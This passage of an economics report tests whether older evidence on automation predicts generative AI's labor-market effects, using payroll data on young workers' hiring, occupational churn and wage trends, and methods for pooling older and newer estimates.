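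*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* also runs a test that does not rely on a single date. It updates each occupation's exposure whenever AI models become able to do more of its tasks, and checks whether employment changes afterwards. One version of this regression allows the slope between exposure and employment to differ after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Updating exposure over time makes a false result less likely, since interest rates do not rise and fall with the release of new models. But the test needs accurate exposure scores for each date, and it will miss effects that appear only after firms have reorganized their work.

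### How much old data to keep

Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that even when a break has occurred, discarding all the data from before it is often a mistake. The earlier data bias the estimated slope toward its old value, but they also make the estimate less noisy, and the reduction in noise can improve the forecast more than the bias harms it.

The table applies this reasoning to the invented slopes, with standard errors of 0.2 for the old data and 0.4 for the new. It shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in the estimate of the current slope.

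| True change in the slope | All old data plus new data | Latest quarter of old data plus new data | New data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

If the slope did not change, using all the data is best. If it rose by 0.45, nearly doubling, keeping a quarter of the old data is better than keeping all or none. Discarding all the old data is best only when the change is large. The forecaster doesn't know the true change, so one practical method is to try several starting dates for the data and see which would have predicted recent observations best.

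For generative AI, the latest pre-break data cover the pandemic and the hiring boom that followed, so they may be a worse guide than data from 2015 to 2019. The reasoning above doesn't account for this, because it assumes that all the old data follow the same relationship.

*Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (2025) begins its statistical analysis in June 2022 to avoid a visible break in job postings around that time. However, this leaves only five full months before ChatGPT's release, too few to check whether exposed occupations were already declining.

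### Changes in the mix of occupations

Economists can also look for a break without exposure scores, by measuring how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. The Budget Lab at Yale University uses a dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the changes in each occupation's share of employment, ignoring whether they are gains or losses. Suppose clerks fall from 30% to 25% of workers, cooks fall from 40% to 38%, and nurses rise from 30% to 37%. The changes add up to 14 percentage points, so the index is 7%, the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

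The Budget Lab compares changes in the mix of jobs since November 2022 with changes after 1984, for computers, and after 1996, for the internet. Its first report covered 33 months. If generative AI were automating jobs on a large scale, employment should have fallen in the jobs at greatest risk, but Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the labor market was broadly stable. *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026), which covers the latest update, reports that the mix has changed slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers or the internet, but along a similar path. The 2025 report, quoted in Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025), noted that the faster change "predates the widespread introduction of AI in the workforce."

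This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval across the whole labor market. It is weaker evidence that the old relationships still hold, because the index combines every cause of change and could miss a large effect on a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll sample. Even if all of them worked in exposed occupations and 19% had to find other work, the index would rise by at most 1.4 points. Similarity to the computer era isn't wholly reassuring either, because computers eventually eliminated much clerical work.

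Deming and colleagues compared periods since 1880 using a similar measure, which they call churn. They add up the absolute changes in employment shares across about 20 groups of occupations, without halving the total. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales occupations fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment, which adds 1.7 points, and business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4 points.

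Churn from 2010 to 2019 was among the lowest on record, and it had also been low in the 1990s. When Deming and colleagues extended the period to 2022, churn was higher than in any period since the 1970s. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so it can't have caused the increase. The pandemic is a much more likely explanation.

Churn was only slightly greater from 2010 to 2024 than from 2010 to 2022. At the same average pace, the two extra years would have added about 17%. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figure comes from a different survey, but it gives no sign that the mix of occupations began to change faster once people had generative AI.

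## Checking older predictions against data since 2022

By the summer of 2026, payroll records and national surveys covered about three and a half years of generative AI, long enough to check some of the predictions that follow from studies of robots, software and patents. In the table, a prediction has held if employment, hiring or pay moved as predicted, whether or not AI was the cause.

| Prediction | Older evidence behind it | Result so far |
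|---|---|---|
| Total employment may rise or fall | Robots, early machine learning | Cannot yet be judged |
| Exposed occupations decline relative to others | Robots, software | Held for young Americans, not clearly for other workers |
| Demand shifts away from educated workers | Forecast by Schmidt and colleagues | Cannot yet be judged |
| Employers hire fewer people into exposed jobs | German robots, telephone operators | Held |
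| Older incumbents lose the most jobs | Patents since 1910 | Failed so far |
| Pay falls more than employment | Forecast by Schmidt and colleagues | Failed so far |
| Incumbents' own earnings fall | Patents matched to earnings records | Cannot yet be judged |

### Total employment

Robot studies found losses in some countries and gains in others, so they were consistent with almost any change in total employment. So far, employment has kept growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP payroll records from American firms that appeared in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. Their full-time employment rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It rose about 4% in the fifth of occupations with the highest beta scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

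Employment at these firms grew faster than in the country as a whole, partly because the sample leaves out firms that closed. But Canadian employment grew too. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, sorted jobs by exposure and by complementarity, meaning how far AI would support the people in a job instead of replacing them. Complementarity is high in nursing, where someone has to be responsible for a patient's safety. In jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, such as accounting and data entry, employment grew about 10% for men and 5% for women between November 2022 and December 2025. Neither increase differed significantly from growth in other jobs.

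*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found no significant difference in total employment between French firms that use AI intensively and other French firms. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because the record is short and firms' adoption is still modest.

These figures are inconsistent with any forecast of mass unemployment by 2026. The robot studies as a group allowed for both gains and losses, so the figures can't refute them collectively. The figures also don't show how much employment would have grown without AI, because the missing intercept affects these comparisons as much as the older ones.

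### Exposed occupations and educated workers

Studies of robots and software agreed on a narrower prediction, that exposed occupations would decline relative to others. Across all ages, the payroll data show only a slight relative decline, with growth in the most exposed occupations two percentage points below the average, and the Canadian survey shows no clear difference.

The older estimates may have implied a difference too small to detect by now. In the forecast by Schmidt and colleagues, demand for labor in high-education occupations falls by 0.65% a year relative to low-education ones, or about 2.3% over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed occupations among workers aged 50 and over, the standard error was 2.9 points, so a true difference of 2.3 points would usually go undetected.

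Evidence on educated workers is mixed. In Canada, employment of people with a bachelor's degree grew between 10% and 20%, depending on the type of job, while it hardly grew for people with a high school education or less. Mehdi and Frenette attribute some of this to the kinds of jobs people hold. Data entry and clerical jobs have been shrinking for years, while digital technology jobs, which employ many graduates, have been growing. The forecast covers only AI's contribution, so strong growth for graduates doesn't refute it. But among young Americans in the payroll data, employment fell in occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees and rose in those where fewer than 30% do.

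The distinction between technology that replaces workers and technology that helps them has matched the data better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured it using Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, which separate uses in which Claude does a task from those in which it assists a person. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower where the share of automating uses was one standard deviation higher. Assisting uses had no clear relationship with employment in that age group. Among workers aged 41 to 49, assisting uses were associated with employment growth about 2.4 points higher.

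Kogan and colleagues had found a similar contrast between labor-saving and labor-augmenting patents. But their rule, based on routine tasks, would probably have classed the technology's effect on much of software development as labor-augmenting, yet employment of young software developers has fallen. A forecaster in 2022 could have kept the distinction but would have needed a different rule for applying it.

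Schmidt and colleagues also expected demand to shift away from occupations with many women. In the ADP payroll data, women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and employment has fallen more steeply for young women than for young men. This fits the forecast, although the sample overrepresents women in exposed jobs relative to the national workforce.

### The gap among young workers

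In the payroll data, employment of 22- to 25-year-old Americans fell to 0.89 of its 2022 level in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose to 1.10 in the other three fifths. The 19% gap comes from dividing the first figure by the second (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ran a separate regression for each age group, using firms in the records since January 2018. The table shows how employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations differed from growth in the least exposed fifth.

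| Age | Difference in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 points | 3.3 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 points | 3.0 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 points | 3.1 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 points | 3.2 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 points | 2.9 |

Only the difference for the youngest group is clearly distinct from zero. The two most exposed fifths of occupations employed 57% of this group in 2022, so an 11% fall there reduced the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations offset most of that, leaving a total decline of about 2%.

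In Canada, employment grew slowly among young people, but the slow growth was not concentrated in jobs exposed to AI. Mehdi and Frenette found that employment rose about 5% among people aged 15 to 29 and 10% among those aged 30 to 49. Their populations grew by 9% and 11%, so employment per person fell by about 4% in the younger group and 1% in the older one. Within each age group, employment growth did not differ significantly by exposure. The main exception was coding, where the number of workers under 30 stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 grew.

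The Canadian group's wide age band may hide a gap like the American one. If people aged 22 to 25 made up a third of the group and had an 18-point gap, while the rest had none, the gap for the whole group would be only 6 points.

### Doubts about its size

The American gap shrinks when the regression controls for education. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates reduces the estimate for the youngest workers from −17.9 to −9.1 points (standard error 5.3). In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, the estimate shrinks from −19.3 to −5.9 points and is no longer statistically significant.

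The better figure depends on why education matters. If young graduates have had trouble finding work because the pandemic disrupted their studies, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. If AI mainly does work that people learn at college, controlling for education removes part of that effect. These data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because exposure and education are so closely correlated. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

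Employment trends before ChatGPT are another reason for caution. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell about 30. About 13 points of that decline reversed the pandemic gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the remaining 17 need another explanation, because the exposed occupations had returned to their earlier relative position by November 2022 and kept falling. This makes a simple return to normal unlikely, but some other lasting change may have affected educated young workers at the same time.

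National survey data show a much smaller gap. The researchers compared ADP data with the American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau survey, for 2022 to 2024. The table shows the difference in growth between the most and least exposed fifths for the youngest workers.

| Sector | ADP | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
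| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the national figure runs from −5.5 to +1.1 points, so the survey alone doesn't establish a gap. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, which suggests that the decline there is real. In the public and caring sectors, they differ even in direction. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents explain part of this difference, and without weights the survey's overall gap is −4.7 points.

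Young people whom ADP's clients did not hire may also have found similar jobs at firms outside the sample, which includes few small businesses. Multiplying the 19% by the number of young Americans in exposed jobs therefore does not give a reliable estimate of the national loss. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also reports that estimates which adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

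### Disagreement about the cause

Several economists accept that exposed young workers have done badly but doubt that AI caused it. They point to interest rates and remote work, in addition to the objection by Frank and colleagues that exposed jobs weakened before ChatGPT. Controlling for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the American estimate almost unchanged, at −17.8 points, and controlling for remote work shrinks it only to −15.2. But the interest-rate measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how the rate increases of 2022 affected offices.

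Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, or because they defined "junior" by the seniority of the role rather than by age. The effects of remote work and AI exposure are hard to separate in any country. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that in France, too, jobs that people can do from home are easier to automate.

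A further Statistics Canada study, published in November 2026, found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth unemployment in Canada had already fallen from 14.6% in September 2025 to 12.6% in July 2026, according to TD Economics. AI improved quickly over those months, so this fall would be unexpected if AI were the main cause of high youth unemployment. AI could still be a smaller cause in particular occupations.

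Swedish researchers attribute part of the change to a weaker economy and part to generative AI. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that the economy explains most of the fall in job advertisements. But it also reports that young people are finding it harder to get work in AI-related fields, while employment of older workers in those fields is rising.

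The age pattern and the link with automating uses are the best evidence that AI contributed to the American gap. There is no obvious reason why high interest rates would hurt young people mainly in occupations where Claude does tasks by itself. Employment of the most exposed young workers also fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most. That evidence is weaker, because those states may have been recovering from larger technology booms.

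### Hiring or layoffs

Earlier automation often reduced employment by reducing the hiring of new workers. German manufacturers that adopted robots kept their workers and hired fewer young people, and young women stopped becoming telephone operators when their city got dial service. The same has happened since 2022. In the American payroll data, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in barely exposed ones. Layoffs would have made the drop smaller in the highly exposed occupations, so the gap in young workers' employment between the two groups came from hiring.

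France shows a similar pattern. Bergeaud and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, while contract terminations have fallen too. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations. Hiring can fall for many reasons, so neither number measures AI's effect.

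Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) compared firms instead of occupations. They used résumés and job postings covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. AI World reports that junior hiring at adopters slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing. That is surprisingly soon after firms gained access to ChatGPT, so adopters may have differed from other firms in ways that would have reduced junior hiring anyway.

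A cut in hiring reduces the number of young workers long before it reduces the number of older ones. Suppose that equal numbers of people enter an occupation at 22 each year and stay for 40 years. If employers take on 19% fewer entrants for four years, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 19%. The whole occupation shrinks by only 1.9%, because four years of entrants are a tenth of the total. Beginners can therefore suffer a serious loss even when the differences across all ages are small.

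The example also implies that over the next few years, as the smaller groups of entrants get older, the gap should spread to people in their late twenties and early thirties, even if employers start hiring beginners normally again. If later data don't show this, the missing entrants probably joined these occupations a few years late.

However, American employers in general have hired and dismissed fewer people since 2022, which hurts the young most because they are looking for a first job. Exposed jobs are also more likely to require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

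There are also some signs of layoffs. DG Trésor reports that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and information technology. Hyman and colleagues (2026), cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence in California unemployment claims of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. The prediction of reduced hiring has held so far, but the older evidence also implied that if employment fell quickly, employers would eventually have to dismiss workers.

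### Why older workers show no gap

The patent history by Schmidt and colleagues seems to conflict with the payroll data. They estimated that older incumbents lost the most and young incumbents the least, and they expected AI to follow that pattern, but since 2022 the gap has appeared among young workers.

Part of the conflict arises because the studies compare different groups. Schmidt and colleagues followed the same generation from one census to the next, whereas the payroll study compares people aged 22 to 25 in 2022 with people that age in 2026. About nine-tenths of the later group were under 22 when ChatGPT came out. Most of them were entrants, so they should be compared with the historical figure for entrants. Most of the young incumbents of 2022 are now in their late twenties.

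The two sets of estimates also use different units. The historical estimates give the loss over ten years for each additional standard deviation of exposure, while the payroll estimates compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations over 43 months. If exposure follows a bell curve, the averages of those fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, and 43 months is 0.36 of a decade. The product of 2.8 and 0.36 is about 1.0, so the two adjustments cancel. If effects also grow in proportion to exposure and time, the old and new figures are directly comparable.

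| Historical group | Historical loss | Closest group in the payroll data | Payroll estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | −9.1 | Aged 22–25 | −17.9 (−25 to −11) |
| Incumbents aged 16–25 | −2.4 | Aged 26–30 | −4.8 (−11 to +2) |
| Incumbents aged 26–45 | −6.7 | Aged 35–40 | +0.1 (−6 to +6) |
| Incumbents aged 46–65 | −11.4 | Aged 50 and over | −0.9 (−7 to +5) |

Young incumbents have done about as well as the historical evidence implied, given how imprecise both estimates are. Entrants have done worse than it implied. The clearest mismatch is among the oldest workers, who were predicted to lose about 11 points but have lost almost nothing.

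Slow adoption might explain the result for the oldest group. If only a third of the expected effect had arrived by now, the prediction for that group would be about −4 points, well within the payroll interval. But the same adjustment would shrink the prediction for entrants to −3 points, moving it further from the actual figure of −18.

The timing could differ between groups. An employer can stop recruiting trainees in a month, while an experienced worker's skills may take years to lose their value. In that case, older workers' losses are still to come. The ten-year history can't show whether earlier technologies followed this order, because it has no figures for the years in between.

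The historical figures also include some losses that the payroll comparison can miss. A person who was 60 at one census and had retired by the next counted as a loss, and exposure may have encouraged early retirement. In the payroll data, people who turn 50 keep joining the oldest group, which can offset retirements. This could explain part of the mismatch, though widespread early retirement should still have reduced the group's employment.

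AI may favor experience more than earlier inventions did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Language models learn from text, so what they contain is closer to a new graduate's knowledge than to an experienced worker's. Only the result for tacit knowledge remains statistically significant after controlling for education.

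The historical prediction for older incumbents has failed since 2022, and differences in definitions don't fully explain the mismatch. The prediction could still come true over ten years. The studies of German robots and telephone operators were a better guide to who would be affected first.

### Wages or jobs

Schmidt and colleagues forecast that most of the adjustment will come through pay, because they assume a labor supply elasticity of only 0.42. If that elasticity held for young workers, a 19% relative fall in their employment would come with a fall of about 39% in their relative pay.

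This has not happened in the payroll data, where base pay has followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations at every age. Starting pay for young people shows no clear relationship with exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay after inflation grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference is small compared with the gap in employment. The figures omit bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so total pay may have fallen more than the figures show.

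Employers rarely cut wages in the short run, which may be why they reduced hiring instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest, based on Autor and Thompson's work on expertise, that AI may lower pay in some occupations by removing expert tasks and raise it in others by removing inexpert ones, leaving average pay little changed.

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* appears to show the reverse, with AI changing pay but not jobs. It uses American survey data to estimate what would have happened in each exposed occupation without ChatGPT. Each estimate is a weighted average of less exposed occupations that had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. After the release, weekly earnings in the exposed occupations rose by $89 more than estimated, in 2010 dollars, and unemployment hardly changed.

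The unemployment result is consistent with the gap among young workers. Official surveys classify unemployed people by their last occupation, so a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. A fall in hiring can therefore leave an occupation's unemployment rate unchanged.

Weaker hiring can even raise average earnings. Suppose an occupation has 90 experienced workers who earn $2,000 a week and 10 beginners who earn $1,000. If the number of beginners drops to 8, the average rises from $1,900 to about $1,918, although nobody has had a raise. This effect is too small to explain the whole $89.

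A change in the survey may explain more. Until April 2024, the survey recorded no weekly earnings above $2,884. Since then, it has recorded the highest earners' pay as the average for the top 3%, which raises recorded pay mainly in well-paid occupations. Those are often the occupations exposed to AI, and the sharp rise in exposed occupations' earnings came in 2024 and 2025. The researchers describe the new rule but mention no correction for it, so their estimate is weak evidence that AI has raised pay.

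The same paper reports that Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed workers in 11 occupations in Denmark and found no significant effect on earnings or hours, although productivity rose. The earnings result agrees with the American payroll data. The survey provides little evidence about entrants, because it leaves out people whom employers did not hire.

The older finding that incumbent workers lose earnings remains untested. Much of the decline that Kogan and colleagues measured fell on people who lost their jobs, and the payroll comparison covers only people who stayed with their employer. People who lose their jobs may be having a harder time than before. The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed workers from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work.

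## Deciding how much weight an older estimate deserves

Since 2022, the data have matched some predictions based on earlier automation and contradicted others. Forecasters often have two estimates of the same effect, an older one from robots or software and a less precise one from a few years of generative AI. To combine them, they can first adjust the older estimate for differences between the workers exposed then and now. They can then use the variation in past technologies' effects to judge how far generative AI's effect may be from the average.

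### Adjusting for who is exposed

Suppose researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when they can do so. In the simplest case, the researchers use what Pearl and Bareinboim call a transport formula:

effect in New York = Σ (effect on an age group in Los Angeles) × (that group's share of New York's population).

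The formula also works with occupations instead of age groups. Suppose software reduced employment by 6% among exposed clerks and 1% among exposed managers. If 80% of the workers exposed to software were clerks and the rest managers, the average loss was 5%. If only 40% of the workers exposed to generative AI are clerks and the rest managers, the formula predicts an average loss of 3%.

That prediction is right only if AI affects clerks and managers as software did. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this kind of assumption can fail. Suppose the trial recorded people's language skills instead of their age, but only age affects how they respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers learn those skills at a younger age, people with equal skills in the two cities will tend to differ in age, and the treatment will affect them differently. Weighting by language skills then gives the wrong answer, even if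 both cities have the same mix of ages. Researchers can't detect the error from the data, because the trial didn't record age.

Routine work is an imperfect proxy for what machines can do, because they can now do other work too. Job titles are also imperfect, since a clerk in 2022 did different work from a clerk in 1985.

The formula also works only if every group appears in the old data. Suppose the workers exposed to AI are 40% clerks, 30% managers and 30% translators, and the software study included no translators. The clerks and managers together contribute a loss of 2.7 percentage points. The translators contribute 0.3 times an effect that nobody has measured. If that effect could range from a 20% loss to a 10% gain, the forecast ranges from −8.7% to +0.3%.

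The weights should be based on the workforce before generative AI. If AI moves people out of clerical jobs, the share of clerks in 2026 already reflects part of the effect that the forecaster is trying to predict.

Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers tend to list threats to applying an estimate in a new setting but seldom state the assumptions that would justify doing so. They recommend drawing a causal diagram and marking every mechanism that may differ between the two settings. For generative AI, a forecaster would mark which tasks the machine does and how much it saves, but might leave customers' response to lower prices unmarked. If every mechanism is marked, no part of the older estimate carries over, and the forecaster has to estimate the effect from new data alone.

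### Treating technologies as draws from a distribution

Reweighting adjusts for who is exposed, but not for how generative AI itself differs from robots and software. A forecaster can allow for that difference by treating past technologies as draws from a distribution and generative AI as the next draw.

Suppose five past technologies changed an occupation's annual employment growth by −0.50, −0.31, −0.10, +0.11 and +0.30 percentage points for each 10 points of exposure. The average is −0.1. A forecast for a sixth technology based on this average has two sources of error. Effects vary across technologies, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and an average of only five effects is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.14. The combined standard deviation of the forecast is √(0.32² + 0.14²) = 0.35.

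Now suppose data since 2022 give an estimate of −0.6 with a standard error of 0.30. The usual method weights each number by one divided by its variance, so the weight on the older forecast is

(1 ÷ 0.35²) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.35² + 1 ÷ 0.30²) = 0.42.

Combining the two estimates, which statisticians call partial pooling, gives 0.42 × (−0.1) + 0.58 × (−0.6) = −0.39. The result has a standard deviation of 0.23, smaller than that of either estimate alone.

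The next table keeps the average at −0.1 and changes only how much the past technologies disagree.

| Spread among past technologies | Standard deviation of the older forecast | Weight on the older forecast | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.175 | 0.75 | −0.23 |
| As in the example | 0.35 | 0.42 | −0.39 |
| Twice as large | 0.70 | 0.16 | −0.52 |

A forecaster who ignored the spread and used only the 0.14 would give the older forecast a weight of 0.82 and arrive at −0.19. That amounts to assuming that generative AI is exactly like the average past technology. More studies of robots don't solve this problem, because they make the figure for robots more precise but robots are still only one of the five draws.

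It is hard to know how much labor effects vary between technologies. Estimates for robots alone range from losses in the United States to gains in Japan. Much of the evidence comes from the unusually stable years between 1990 and 2017. Deming and colleagues find that earlier changes in the mix of jobs were much larger. The share of American workers in agriculture fell from 40% at the start of the twentieth century to less than 2% today, and the share in blue-collar production and manual jobs fell from nearly half in 1960 to 20%. A sample of recent technologies may therefore understate how much a new one can differ.

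The new estimate's standard error can also be misleading, because it leaves out the possibility that high interest rates or the end of the hiring boom caused part of the change. If the forecaster thinks such influences could easily add or subtract 0.3, the new estimate's standard deviation rises from 0.30 to 0.42, the weight on the older forecast rises to 0.60, and the combined estimate becomes −0.30. Doubt about whether AI caused the recent changes is thus a reason to rely more on older evidence. More data would lower the older forecast's weight, provided they also resolved that doubt. In the original example, halving the new standard error to 0.15 would cut that weight to 0.16.

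### How well economic models transfer

Economists often hope that a model with an explicit theory of behavior will predict better in new settings than a statistical pattern. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using data from 44 groups of experimental subjects. The subjects had stated what sure sum they considered as good as a particular gamble, such as an even chance of $10 or nothing. The researchers fitted models to one group's answers and used them to predict another's.

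The study compared two economic theories of choice under risk with two machine-learning methods. Machine learning was slightly more accurate in 38 of the 44 cases within a single group, but it was less reliable across groups. The table shows results for one method of each kind. The last column compares the error in a new group with the smallest error any tested method achieved when fitted to that group directly.

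| Method | Average error within a group, relative to random forest | Error in a new group, relative to the best fit (81% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory (economic model) | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest (machine learning) | 1 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

In data from 30 countries, where almost all the groups had judged the same gambles, the economic models predicted only about as well as the other kind of method. Theory helped when the gambles changed, because it linked one gamble to another, but it did not help when people in the new group responded differently to the same gamble.

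A similar distinction may apply to automation. A task model can help if generative AI takes over different tasks but firms and customers respond as before. If their responses have changed, the model's parameters are as outdated as any older coefficient. The analogy is loose because choosing between gambles is much simpler than running a firm.

Andrews and colleagues also calculate how reliably past errors indicate the size of future ones. Suppose a forecaster fits a model to one past technology at a time, uses it to predict each of the others, and records the largest error. With n past technologies, there is at least an (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1) probability that the error for a new technology will be no larger. This minimum is 96% for 44 groups of subjects, but only 67% for five technologies.

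Even the 67% guarantee assumes that generative AI comes from the same distribution as the earlier technologies. If the new distribution could make any given result up to twice or half as likely, the guarantee drops to 44%. If generative AI can have effects that no earlier technology could have had, there is no guarantee.

The researchers doubt that data from before and after a major change meet their method's basic assumption. The method would still work with many pairs of earlier forecasts and outcomes, such as one pair for each past technology. For automation, economists have only a few such pairs, including those for robot adoption and offshoring.

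### When each kind of estimate helps

An older estimate is more likely to hold for generative AI if it depends mainly on how customers or workers behave than if it depends on what the machine does.

| Kind of estimate | Informs a forecast when | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|
| Demand elasticity | customers buy the same product at prices near those in the old data | the market is saturated, the product is new, or the price falls much further |
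| Cost of job loss | the speed of decline and the help for workers are similar | many occupations shrink at once |
| Worker mobility | the jobs people used to move into are still hiring | AI also does the work in those jobs |
| Elasticity of substitution | the machine still needs a worker for part of the task | the machine can do the task alone |
| Robot coefficient | it serves only as evidence of which workers lose relative to others | a forecaster converts it into jobs lost to AI |
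| Occupational ranking | it describes the same technology at a similar level of ability | it describes another technology or much weaker models |

Demand elasticities are the easiest to defend, but only for price changes like those in the data. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 10% price cut raises sales by about 17%, but a 90% cut would raise them 32-fold, which is absurd for a service such as tax preparation.

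Estimates of workers' losses depend on institutions and on the state of the labor market. In a comment published with the forecast by Schmidt and colleagues, the economist William Kerr notes that Swedes in declining occupations lost about 2.1% of their working years, in addition to the earnings losses already described. Kerr and three co-authors are studying similar declines in Norway from 2007 to 2024 and in the United States from 2000 to 2020. These comparisons would show how much the losses vary between countries, which a forecaster needs to know before applying the Swedish figures elsewhere.

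Mobility estimates, like the evidence on telephone operators, come from workers who still had other jobs open to them. Operators could become typists, and when streaming put video rental stores out of business, their clerks could look for much the same work in other stores. An estimate based on those clerks would be too optimistic for a bookkeeper if AI is also shrinking payroll and billing jobs.

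Published elasticities of substitution run from 0.9 to 4.63, so any single estimate should get less weight than its precision suggests. A forecaster can treat the published values as draws from a distribution, as in the pooling example, and report the resulting range.

Exposure rankings can fail even when they describe the right technology. Kerr notes that coal miners' jobs depend less on mining machines than on solar panels and batteries. Comparing a miner's tasks with what solar panels do would show no exposure. Kerr adds that companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robots. If they succeed, rankings that treat AI as purely cognitive will miss many of the jobs it affects.

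### The case that the past is no guide

Several researchers, including Yong Suk Lee, think that more capable AI will fall outside past experience. Lee co-wrote the study in which the effect of American robots changed from negative to positive. In *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, Lee (2026) argues that economists' estimates describe the conditions under which they were made. Economists can allow for a changed parameter, but extrapolation is much harder if the set of tasks and occupations is changing too.

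MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human labor has always complemented machines. A factory that kept adding machines eventually ran short of people to work with them, so people remained valuable. All the older estimates come from economies where this was true. Systems that can do most cognitive tasks could change that, because a firm could add the equivalent of more workers by buying computing power. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect physical industry to change relatively gradually at first, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots.

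*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In the long run, a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to reproduce their work. If the computing power needed to reproduce an hour of someone's work would be worth $20 in its best other use, their hourly wage tends toward $20. Output keeps growing as firms add computing power, so labor's share of national income approaches zero. An elasticity estimated from robots has little bearing on such an economy.

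Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the older division between routine and non-routine tasks no longer shows which ones can be automated. In their view, AI can take over any task with a usable measure of success, however much training it once required. Writing in February 2026, they expected AI to transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months. But their theory includes a new constraint, the limited time people have to check what AI produces.

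Kerr adds that automating the last human task can bring a disproportionate gain. If people still do one final step in a warehouse, the building has to be near workers and laid out so that they can move around it. Once a machine does that step, the owner can change the location and layout. Kerr visited a heavily automated warehouse several stories tall, where most goods sat on deep shelves that workers could not easily reach. The machines tracked every item, so the company no longer had to group goods by type or owner. An estimate from partly automated warehouses would miss most of this gain.

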